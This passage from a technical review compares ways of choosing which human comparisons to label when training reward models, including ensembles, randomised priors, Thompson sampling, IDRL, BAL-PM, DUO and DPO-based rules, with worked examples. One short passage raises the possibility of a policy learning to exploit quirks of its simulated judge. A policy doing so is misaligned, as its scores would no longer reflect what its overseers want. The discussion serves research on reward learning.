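Retraining also takes time, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 labels in advance from each of six people, on a simulated maze task, because updating an ensemble between queries took too long. It then compared 15 labels chosen by ensemble disagreement with 15 chosen at random. Random choice did slightly better within each person's 100 labels and slightly worse in the combined pool of 600, but 15 labels are too few to settle which method is better. The paper suggests that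 choosing well matters more as the pool grows, since disagreement consistently beat random choice on its much larger original dataset.

### Keeping members apart where labels are missing

Resampling cannot make members differ in a region that nobody has labelled, because every resample lacks the same comparisons. Random starting weights can, but ordinary training may remove the difference. Suppose three linear reward models have two features, and people have compared only pairs that differ in the first. Training on these labels doesn't change the second weight, which started at −1.2, 0.3 and 1.1 in the three models. But developers often add weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. After enough training, the second weight is close to zero in all three models. Each model then predicts about 0.5 for a new pair that differs only in the second feature, so the ensemble's variance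 is close to zero even though nobody has labelled a pair of that kind.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) changed the penalty so that it pulls each member towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero. In the example, the three models' second weights stay at −1.2, 0.3 and 1.1, so the models predict 0.23, 0.57 and 0.75 for the new pair, a variance of 0.046.

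Randomised prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer studied in 2018, serve the same purpose in another way. The score from member k is the sum of two networks:

r_k(y) = prior_k(y) + trained_k(y).

Each member's prior network has fixed random weights. The trained network learns to correct the prior's errors where there are labels, so the members' scores converge there. Elsewhere the priors go uncorrected and the scores stay apart. Even if weight decay shrinks the trained network to zero, each member's score falls back to its own prior, so the scores still differ.

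In a deep network the separation is only approximate, because a label on one pair also changes the predictions for other pairs. Ensemble members may still come to agree where labels are missing, and no prior can help detect an error that they all learn from the same labels.

Random priors and resampled labels contribute to the spread in different places. In the two-feature posterior described earlier, 20 labels on the first feature reduced the variance of its weight to 1/5.2, or 0.192, while the variance of the second weight stayed at 1. Now suppose each member of an ensemble draws its starting weights from the same prior and is pulled back towards them. Its first weight ends up close to a weighted average of the value that the labels favour, which counts for 4.2/5.2, and its own starting value, which counts for 1/5.2. Each source adds its share squared times its own variance, which is 1/4.2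 for the value that the labels favour and 1 for the starting value:

| Weight | Labels | Variance from random priors | Variance from resampled labels | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 20 | 0.037 | 0.155 | 0.192 |
| Second feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Together the two sources reproduce the posterior. An ensemble with random priors whose members are all trained on the same labels has less than a fifth of the correct variance on the first feature. The two Google DeepMind methods described below train every member on the same labels, so they probably understate uncertainty where some labels exist. That may do little harm when choosing queries, because the rule only requires uncertainties to be ranked correctly, and the second feature still ranks as more uncertain.

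### Epistemic neural networks

Both methods use ensembles formulated as epistemic neural networks. Such a network takes an extra input z, the epistemic index, and gives a score r(y | z) that depends on it. Each random draw of z, held fixed, gives one plausible reward function. An ensemble is the simplest case, where z is a whole number that selects a member. Other designs can make one network behave like many by feeding z into it directly.

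One way to test whether the spread among an ensemble's predictions is informative is to predict two human judgments of the same pair of outputs. Suppose one reward model gives output A a 0.5 chance of winning, while an ensemble has two equally plausible members that give it 0.1 and 0.9. Both predict 0.5 for a single judgment, so testing accuracy on single judgments can't tell them apart. For two judgments, the single model gives a probability of 0.25 that A wins both times, while the ensemble gives 0.41, the average of 0.01 and 0.81. If the judgments usually agree, the ensemble has made the better joint prediction.

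Dwaracherla and colleagues ran this type of test on models trained with 40,000 queries. Their ensemble predicted single answers about as well as one reward model, but it predicted several answers jointly much better. They treat this as a sanity check that the ensemble's spread is informative. The result is an average over many queries, so the spread could still be small on the model's worst mistakes.

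### Choosing between likely winners

The 2024 experiments compared ways of using such an ensemble. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them. A simulated rater then chose between the two. The rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It sampled each choice from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time on average. The learner was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's frozen embedding, and the researchers updated these networks after every 32 labels.

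The policy never changed. To measure performance, the researchers let the reward model pick the best of 100 new responses, and recorded how likely the simulated rater was to prefer that pick to an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. They tested four selection rules:

- Passive choice takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration needs only one reward model and favours responses with high scores.
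- Infomax is the variance rule, applied to all pairs among the 100 responses.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one member of the ensemble and takes its top-scoring response, then draws another member and takes that one's favourite. If the two responses are the same, it draws again, up to 30 times.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many labels to match what passive choice achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, even though both rules used an ensemble of the same design. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps collecting labels for responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

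In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had mean scores of 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5, and C's score was by far the least certain. The variance rule always compares B with C. Under the same posterior, A has a 51% chance of being the best of the three, B has 35% and C has 14%. Double Thompson sampling therefore compares A with B about 63% of the time, A with C 23% and B with C 13%. Most labels help decide between the two responses most likely to be best, but some still test C.

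Part of the tenfold figure probably reflects how the test works. The final score depends on ranking the best few of 100 responses correctly, but two responses chosen at random are both in the top ten less than 1% of the time. Any rule that favours high scores therefore has an advantage over passive choice, even without an uncertainty estimate. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration both favour high scores, so the gap between them is a better measure of what the ensemble adds. The paper calls that improvement dramatic but gives no ratio.

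The researchers picked one prompt to illustrate how the ensemble can help. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong response, but the ensemble was uncertain enough that its interval of two standard deviations still included values that favoured the right one. Further labels moved the average back above one half. Boltzmann exploration, which used no such interval, ended with the wrong preference after 40,000 queries.

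### A hundred members on a nine-billion-parameter model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* extends this work by training the policy as well as the reward model. Asghari and colleagues started from a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with about 9 billion parameters. They removed its final word-prediction layer and put 201 small networks on top of the embedding. The main one gives the score that trains the policy. The other 200 form an ensemble with randomised prior functions, made up of 100 pairs that each combine a fixed prior network with a trained one. Together, the added networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

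Training repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For every pair of responses to a prompt, the 100 members each predict the probability that the first one wins. The pair with the highest variance goes to the simulated judge.
3. The 64 answers update the main reward model, including the language model underneath it.
4. The same answers update each of the 100 trained networks, this time with the language model held fixed.
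5. The main reward model updates the policy, which then writes responses to the next batch.

The policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response according to p − ½ + ε, where p is the predicted chance that it beats another response to the same prompt. The researchers call the small constant ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results.

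The ensemble affects only the choice of pairs. In one example from before any training, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble members had not yet learned from any labels, so the variance came entirely from random networks applied to the embeddings. Every random network gives similar scores to similar embeddings, so the rule starts out by selecting responses that differ and avoids asking people to compare paraphrases.

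The variance rule fell behind in 2024 but performed well here, possibly because the candidates now come from a policy that keeps improving. Once the reward model has learned that a kind of response is poor, the policy writes fewer responses of that kind, so the rule wastes fewer labels on them. The researchers did not test double Thompson sampling in the new setting, where it might have done even better.

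### How much of the tenfold gain comes from the ensemble

The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels is relative to offline training, the conventional pipeline described earlier, so it includes the benefit of training online. Comparison with the online baseline, which picks two of the sixteen responses at random, almost completely isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen. The baseline also has a simpler scoring layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that a more complex one did not help.

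Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for both online versions but compare the number of labels needed only with offline training. They write that every alternative to offline training does much better, including online training with random pairs, so some of the tenfold gain does not come from uncertainty estimates. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the paper, says that online training with random pairs helps but does not close the gap with the ensemble. In this experiment, the ensemble itself therefore improves label efficiency by a factor between 1 and 10, and nobody has published a more exact figure. For comparison, Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

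Another baseline refreshes the policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it had not yet refreshed and was still the same as offline training. The only demanding baseline is therefore the online version with random pairs.

The paper's abstract mentions a much larger number. With a million labels, the authors expect their method to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold gain. No experiment used a million labels. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

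w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for that method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n^(c − 1), where c is the new method's b divided by offline training's b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, c has to be about 2.2. If c were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the headline comparison.

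The same simulated judge supplied the training labels and decided the win rates, which makes the comparison between methods consistent. But a policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the judge would score higher on the test, and the method that learned fastest from the judge would also find such quirks fastest. The experiment shows that an ensemble can help a policy score well with a fixed judge using fewer labels. We don't yet know whether the saving is as large with people, who differ from one another and make mistakes that no Bradley–Terry formula describes.

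### When an ensemble asks the same question many times

Mutual information measures the value of one label at a time, but labelling is practical only in batches, since people work in parallel and retraining is slow. If several pairs of responses to the same prompt look informative, a rule that takes the highest-scoring pairs will take all of them, even though labelling one may leave little to learn from the others. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by selecting one pair for each prompt, so no batch can contain the same prompt twice. Methods that choose freely from a fixed pool can still select several pairs from one prompt.

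Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this problem with real human labels. Their pool was about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, the same kind of data that Gleave and Irving used. Their ensemble was a set of small networks on the frozen embedding of a 7-billion-parameter model, and each batch had 320 pairs. When they selected by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and some prompts appeared more than ten times in the first batch. On held-out Reddit comparisons, selecting this way did no better than choosing at random.

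Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards unfamiliar prompts. It gives each candidate pair the score

U + β[ln D(x) − ψ(m(x) + 1)/d],

where U is the ensemble's mutual information for the pair and x is the embedding of the prompt. D(x) is twice the distance to the thirteenth-nearest prompt in the whole dataset, so it is large for prompts in sparse regions. The count m(x) is the number of prompts already chosen that lie within that thirteenth-neighbour distance. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The bracket approximates how much the new prompt would increase the entropy of the selected set, which here means how widely the chosen prompts are spread.

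Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01 and d to 1, so the first chosen neighbour lowers a candidate's score by 0.01 nats, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. A second pair from the same prompt can still enter the batch, but only if the ensemble's uncertainty about it exceeds its uncertainty about the alternatives by enough to offset the penalty. Updating a count takes almost no computation, so BAL-PM can adjust the scores after every selection without retraining the ensemble. The entropy term has the most influence early on, and the ensemble's uncertainty becomes the main influence as unfamiliar prompts run out.

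On Reddit posts, BAL-PM matched the prediction accuracy of random selection with 33% fewer labels. On 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, a kind of text that was not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. Selection by mutual information alone also beat random selection on the news summaries, although BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. Larger base models did not fix the redundancy. With 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts, and mutual information alone still brought no benefit there.

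Diversity alone does not explain the result. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the ensemble's term and selected only for unfamiliar prompts, and also when they removed the entropy term. It was much worse when they replaced mutual information with total predictive uncertainty, which includes noise. That fits their observation that labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons. This is some of the better evidence for ensembles, because the labels came from people and the experiment separates epistemic uncertainty from noise.

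These savings are in predicting preferences, and Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models. They also note that the entropy term depends on the embedding. If nonsensical prompts are scattered widely in the embedding instead of clustered together, BAL-PM will score them as unfamiliar and select them for labeling.

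## The case for policy disagreement

A reward model is used to train a policy, so supporters of policy disagreement conclude that collecting labels to reduce uncertainty about scores is useful only where it would change what the policy does. A ranking posterior or an ensemble can show high uncertainty about outputs that no sensible policy would produce, and labeling those outputs may improve the reward model without improving the policy.

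### Four replies to one request

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article, and two reward functions fit the labels so far equally well.

| Reply | Score under function 1 | Score under function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Long summary | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The headline, repeated | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Blank reply | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The variance rule compares the headline with the blank reply. One function gives the headline a 0.88 chance of winning and the other gives it 0.12, a variance of 0.145. They give the short summary a 0.62 and a 0.38 chance of beating the long one, a variance of only 0.015. But a policy that maximises either function writes a summary, and the two policies differ only in its length. A rule based on policy disagreement therefore compares the two summaries.

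This reasoning also assumes that these are not the only two possibilities. If they were, people's view of the headline would also reveal which length they prefer. An answer favouring the headline would raise the probability of function 1 to 88%, while one favouring the short summary would raise it only to 62%. Comparing two bad replies would then be the better query even for improving the policy.

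Adding the two functions that combine the same scores the other way round, with all four equally likely, leaves the variances unchanged, but an answer about the headline then gives no information about length. A developer who has to pick a length without a label loses 0.25 points on average, because the choice is wrong half the time and a wrong choice loses 0.5. A label on the two summaries cuts the expected loss to 0.19, while a label on the headline leaves it at 0.25. The case for policy disagreement is therefore strongest where people's opinions of bad outputs are little help in predicting their opinions of good ones.

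Researchers have put the idea into practice in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some draw several plausible policies from a posterior and look for queries that distinguish between them. Others restrict queries to what the current policy is likely to do, without comparing policies. Work on language models mostly uses a signal from a single model, such as the entropy of its responses.

### Policies drawn from a posterior

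The idea is older than reward models for language. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a 2014 survey, describes a method from 2009 that treats each sample from a posterior as a separate expert. The method asks a teacher for the right action in the state where the experts' policies differ most.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, applied the idea to comparisons. Their posterior covers the weights of a policy, with no reward function at all. They assume that a person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two short runs looks more like it. Let d(ξ, θ) be the average distance between a run ξ and the runs that a policy with weights θ would produce from the same starting state. Then

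P(the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂) = Φ((d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the person errs.

Their first rule, query by disagreement, draws a starting state, samples two policies from the posterior, and simulates both policies from that state. If the runs differ by more than a threshold on average, the person compares one run from each policy. Otherwise the method tries another state. The rule also makes the comparison easier, because people see runs that visibly differ. The second rule, expected belief change, generates a set of such pairs and picks the one whose answer would change the posterior most on average.

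Wilson and colleagues tested both rules on four simulated control tasks, with a program answering the queries in place of a person. When the task was to get an underpowered car out of a valley by building up speed, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Query by disagreement did slightly worse than expected belief change on every task except balancing a bicycle, but ran about ten times faster. Both rules also clearly helped with balancing a pole on a cart. They helped little with the bicycle, or with swinging up a two-link robot, where 25 random queries were already enough.

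The random baseline was weak. It drew its policies from the prior, without using any of the answers so far, and it often produced runs that were hard to tell apart. Drawing random policies from the posterior would have been a fairer test of the selection rules.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) returned to a posterior over rewards but still focused on policies. In its illustration, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't yet know. Two routes could be best. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs only two queries instead of four, one to rate the apple and one to rate the corn.

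Their method, IDRL, works in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy on each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in expected return, or total reward, is most uncertain.
3. Choose the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

A policy's expected return is f·r, where f lists how often the policy visits each state and r lists the rewards of those states. The difference between two policies' expected returns is (f₁ − f₂)·r, so the reward of any state that both visit equally often cancels out, as the cherry's does. If the posterior over r is normal with covariance K, the variance of the difference is (f₁ − f₂)ᵀK(f₁ − f₂), and the third step picks the query that would reduce this variance most.

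IDRL can still select comparisons between bad outputs. With only the first two reward functions in the summary example, it would select the comparison between the headline and the blank reply. The answer would give 0.33 nats of information about which summary is better, against 0.03 for comparing the summaries directly. With all four functions, comparing the headline with the blank reply would give no information about which summary is better, and IDRL would select the direct comparison.

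The clearest results come from a task where a simulated robot must move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of the robot's behaviour rather than comparing them. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings, meaning how much lower the resulting policy's return was than the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Rule for choosing clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
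|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing clips for what they reveal about the reward in general did no better than choosing at random. IDRL found much better policies, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. The last row shows that much of the gain depends on keeping the candidate policies up to date. This took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

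IDRL's advantage was smaller with comparisons. In a driving simulator, it only slightly beat the rule that maximises information about the reward. On eight standard robot tasks, with a neural-network reward model and 1,400 simulated comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues suspect much of this variation came from which clips were available. Training three extra policies also made each run take about four times as long.

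With large language models, training a separate policy for every sampled reward function would take far more compute. Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the Gemini Nano experiments, is a substitute that needs much less. Each of the two responses it selects is what a policy that picks the best of 100 responses would output under one reward model, so people who compare them are settling a disagreement between two policies. The rule's lead over the variance rule is therefore also evidence for policy disagreement.

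### Judging a query by the behaviour it settles

Policies can be worth comparing by something other than their return. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions, with weights w and w′, behave. The best query is the one after which two draws from the posterior would be most similar on average. They show that this means maximising

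Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The two probabilities give most weight to reward functions that both explain the answer well. One set of draws is enough to score every candidate query, with no need to compute a new posterior for each possible answer.

In the four-function version of the summary example, let f be 1 if two reward functions rank the same reply highest and 0 if they don't. Its average starts at 0.50. A label on the two summaries would raise it to 0.53, and a label on the headline would leave it at 0.50. Mutual information is a special case of the same formula, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w. That choice rewards certainty about every weight, including weights that never affect behaviour.

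Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier rule, from 2020, that finds two plausible reward functions where the best behaviour for each scores badly under the other. People then compare those two behaviours. The software library *APReL* (2021) includes both this rule, which is based on regret, and a similar one based on disagreement. Both rules need a planner that can find the best behaviour for any reward function, whereas the formula above needs only f and the probabilities of the answers.

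Ellis and colleagues tested their approach in three settings where the reward function had to transfer to new conditions. In one, a robot arm fed a patient, and the queries were about one model of arm while the tests used another. In the language experiment, the queries compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and the tests used a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 randomly generated scoring rules based on features such as sentiment and readability. Their approach beat mutual information in all three settings, by up to 85%, according to the paper.

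Unlike mutual information, the new rule could use examples of the target conditions, so some of its gain may come from knowing where the reward function will be used. The experiments also had no random baseline, so they don't show how many labels the rule saves compared with random choice. The method needs samples from a posterior over the weights, and Ellis and colleagues leave its extension to large neural networks for future work.

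### Asking only about what the current policy does

A much simpler approach restricts queries to recent behaviour, without comparing policies. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that, in simulated control tasks, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement often barely beats choosing at random. Many of these methods pick clips from a store of all the agent's past behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that the chosen clips often showed behaviour that the current policy was unlikely to repeat, so the labels did little to improve that policy.

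Their remedy uses a single reward model and no uncertainty estimate. It picks random pairs of clips from the most recent runs, usually the last ten. On a simulated walking task with 100 labels, it reached an average score of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE, a standard method that chose queries by the variance across three reward models. An agent trained on the true reward scored 949. With 60 labels, the new method scored 672, more than PEBBLE's 571 with 150, which implies that it is more than 2.5 times as label-efficient.

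That figure covers the whole method, which also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many pairs of shorter clips. Changing only the choice of queries still improved PEBBLE considerably on the three tasks tested. Results varied widely over the five runs in each setting. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole history made performance worse, even though those queries covered more kinds of behaviour.

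Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Suppose the reward model's average error is at most ε over the situations that the current policy encounters. Then the average error in the estimated value of the policy's actions is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where γ is the discount applied to each later step and α is the error from training the value estimate itself. With γ = 0.99, the reward error counts a hundredfold. The bound doesn't depend on errors in situations the policy never meets, which explains why labels there are wasted for now. But it holds only for the current policy, and the next update may lead the policy into situations where the reward model is much worse.

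A program generated most of these labels from the true reward. In one small test, two people gave 100 labels on a running task, and the method again beat PEBBLE. The human labels also produced a more natural gait. The program rewarded only forward speed, so it ranked a clip of the robot sliding forward while lying down above one of it standing still.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines recent behaviour with an uncertainty estimate. It measures how likely the current policy is to repeat a stored run by summing ln π(a | s), the log-probability the policy gives to each action a in each state s. It excludes runs that score below the average from the candidates, but an old run can still qualify if the policy would probably repeat it.

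DUO then discards every pair for which all three of its reward models predict that the same clip will be preferred. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, and groups similar pairs so that a batch doesn't contain near-duplicates. Because the discarding comes first, DUO drops a pair with predictions of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, which are all above one half, despite their gap of 0.40. It keeps a pair with predictions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, whose gap is only 0.10.

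With simulated labels, DUO outperformed Hu and colleagues' method on two of three movement tasks and did slightly worse on the third. It also did best on three of four manipulation tasks and learned faster on the fourth. Removing any one of its three parts made it worse, so an uncertainty estimate can help even when a method already restricts queries to current behaviour. In a test with one person and 150 queries, a four-legged robot trained with DUO learned to stand and wave a hind leg in all ten trials, while with PEBBLE it hardly stood up. That test did not include Hu and colleagues' simpler method.

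These results are stronger evidence for asking about the policy's current behaviour than for using uncertainty estimates. Hu and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in methods that already take their queries from the current policy, such as language-model training with fresh responses.

### Signals from a single language model

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) tests two signals that need only the model being trained. In each round, the model writes two responses to each of a few thousand prompts. A rule picks 128 pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO retrains the model from its starting weights on all the labels collected so far.

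One signal is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt. Muldrew and colleagues estimate it by sampling eight responses and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities. It is high when the model could write many different things. The other signal is the margin,

|r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)|,

where r̂ is the implicit score that DPO gives each response. A large margin means that the model strongly favours one response over the other.

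Muldrew and colleagues say they prioritise pairs "with higher differences", so their original rule selects the pairs on which the model is most certain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the margin in the same way, but *CoAct* reverses it. *CoAct*'s version is in effect the nearest-to-half rule, which selects the pairs on which the model is least certain.

The difference matters because the original rule tests confident predictions. It would put pair 3 from the earlier example first, while the other rules rank it last or tied for last. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find such cases, where the model might be confidently wrong.

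Muldrew and colleagues' argument rests on how much weight each label carries in DPO training. When the model gives one output a 0.97 probability of being preferred, a label that contradicts it has a weight of 0.97, and one that agrees has a weight of 0.03. On an even pair, the weight is 0.5 either way. If people contradict the model on a share s of such confident pairs, the average weight is 0.97s + 0.03(1 − s), which exceeds 0.5 only if s is more than one half. Average weight somewhat overstates the value of even pairs, since opposite labels on similar pairs can cancel out. Still, choosing confident pairs works best when the model is badly overconfident, which Muldrew and colleagues expect early in training, when its preferences are often wrong.

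They tested the signals on two tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. A 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model completed film reviews, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the trained model's reviews with the original model's, and its summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
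|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On the summaries, the margin rule reached 0.58 with 384 labels, above the 0.56 that random choice reached with 512, so its label efficiency was at least 1.3. On film reviews, it reached 0.87 with 512 labels, almost the 0.88 that random choice reached with 768, so its label efficiency was slightly below 1.5. The first batch brought no clear gain on either task. DPO's implicit score compares the current model with the starting model, so before any training every response scores zero and all the margins are tied.

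Muldrew and colleagues also checked which pairs the rule selected. Compared with random choice, it selected many more pairs on which the model was confidently wrong according to GPT-4. This is rare direct evidence that a selection rule can find confident mistakes, although an AI judge decided what counted as a mistake.

Human judges would make the rule less efficient. GPT-4 gave the same answer to a repeated question more than 90% of the time. If a human judge instead picked the worse response 10% of the time, and the model were right on 95% of its confident pairs, the judge would contradict the model on 14% of those pairs. About two-thirds of those contradictions would be the judge's mistakes, and each mistake would receive nearly the largest possible weight in training.

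*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes another DPO variant, which takes the opposite approach. It sends people only the pairs on which the model's predicted preference is uncertain, and the model labels the others itself. This saves human labels if confident predictions are usually right. On pair 3, though, the model would label A as the winner and train on its own mistake.

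Entropy did little better than random choice, which is unsurprising because it measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a friendly greeting has many good answers, so entropy is high even if nobody cares which one the model gives. A model that invents the same citation every time has low entropy but needs correcting. Muldrew and colleagues sum log-probabilities over all the words in a response, so longer responses also tend to raise the estimate. They acknowledge that entropy alone doesn't capture how well the model reflects the judge's preferences.

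Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. For each response they compute g(y), the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise its implicit score. With z = g(y₁) − g(y₂), they choose the pair with the largest

zᵀV⁻¹z,

where V adds up zzᵀ over the pairs already chosen. This is nearly the variance s² from the posterior over a linear head, with gradients in place of embeddings. The model in training thus supplies its own features, and these change as it learns. V also changes after each choice within a batch, so a second pair much like the first scores lower.

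Gradients of a full language model are too large to store for every response, so Lin and colleagues compute them only for LoRA adapters. These gradients are still 1% to 2% of the model's size, so they use a random projection to reduce each one to about 8,000 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. They report that the method outperformed earlier selection rules on several models and preference datasets.

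The theorem that motivates the rule bounds the error in a predicted score difference by a constant times the square root of zᵀV⁻¹z, plus a small remainder. If this held for real language models with a small enough constant, a pair with a low value of zᵀV⁻¹z could not have a large error, and confidently wrong regions would not exist. But the proof covers very wide, fully connected networks with an extra penalty in training. Lin and colleagues argue that its conclusions extend to the transformers they use. The rule also scales the gradients, so it no longer computes the quantity in the bound.

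### When every plausible policy makes the same mistake

Methods that compare plausible policies decide which outputs matter using the same reward functions they are meant to correct. In the summary example, all four functions score the repeated headline below both summaries, so no policy writes it and policy disagreement never selects it for labeling. If people reading on their phones preferred the headline, every function would be wrong, but the policies would still write summaries and never disagree about the headline.

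Pair 3 shows the more dangerous version of this problem. Policies trained on the five reward models would probably all learn to write outputs like A, so comparing their behaviour wouldn't reveal the problem. Drawing more policies from the same posterior doesn't help if the posterior lacks a feature that people care about, such as whether citations exist. Language-model policies also usually start from the same pretrained model, which makes them more likely to share mistakes.

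Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL's reward model may not generalise well to other environments, because IDRL is designed to find a good policy in one environment. Developers who reuse a reward model on new prompts, or to train a stronger policy, may need it to be accurate about outputs that no current policy produces.

DUO would discard pair 3 because all the reward models agree. Random choice among the current policy's outputs could show it to a person by chance. Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule would select it, but only because the rule selects for strong preferences within one model, without using disagreement between policies.

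## Whether choosing by uncertainty saves labels compared with random choice

Random choice takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong. It also samples each kind of pair in proportion to its frequency. Sceptics of active learning argue that, with language models, these advantages usually match anything an acquisition rule can add.

### No gain on human comparisons of summaries

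In an early test with real human labels, Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a language model with 417 million parameters, small by current standards, on 4,096 comparisons from their pool of Reddit summaries. They compared random choice with the nearest-to-half rule, the variance rule and a form of Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and picks the comparison that member scores highest. Over five runs, none of the three rules was significantly more accurate than random choice after either 1,024 or 4,096 labels, on either new Reddit posts or news summaries.

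They then checked whether the uncertainty estimate was to blame. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, so they knew how noisy each label was and how far each prediction was from the true probability. The variance between ensemble members was only weakly related to error. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42.

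An uncertainty estimate whose correlation with error is only 0.36 is still somewhat informative. If uncertainty and error were both normally distributed, the most uncertain of sixteen pairs would have an error about 0.66 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect estimate. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor estimates largely explain the failure, and they suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike. They also acknowledge that random choice may be a strong baseline on a task as narrow as summarisation. On the same kind of data, Melo and colleagues later matched random choice with a third fewer labels, but only by combining an ensemble with a bonus for unfamiliar prompts.

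### How label noise limits the saving

Better estimates might not have helped much, because the labels were so noisy. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, asked why uncertainty sampling had cut the number of labels needed fivefold in some studies and done worse than random choice in others. They analysed the rule that picks the items with predicted probability nearest to half, using logistic regression, which is also the model used when a linear head is fitted to a fixed embedding.

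Their argument compares the Fisher information in the labels. The rule picks pairs near even odds, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, while a random label provides the average over all pairs. If the pairs are otherwise similar, then

label efficiency ≈ 0.25 / average of p(1 − p).

For any pair, p(1 − p) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the smaller one is the chance that its best guess is wrong. The larger one lies between 0.5 and 1. The average of p(1 − p) therefore lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, which gives

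1/(4 × error) ≤ label efficiency ≤ 1/(2 × error).

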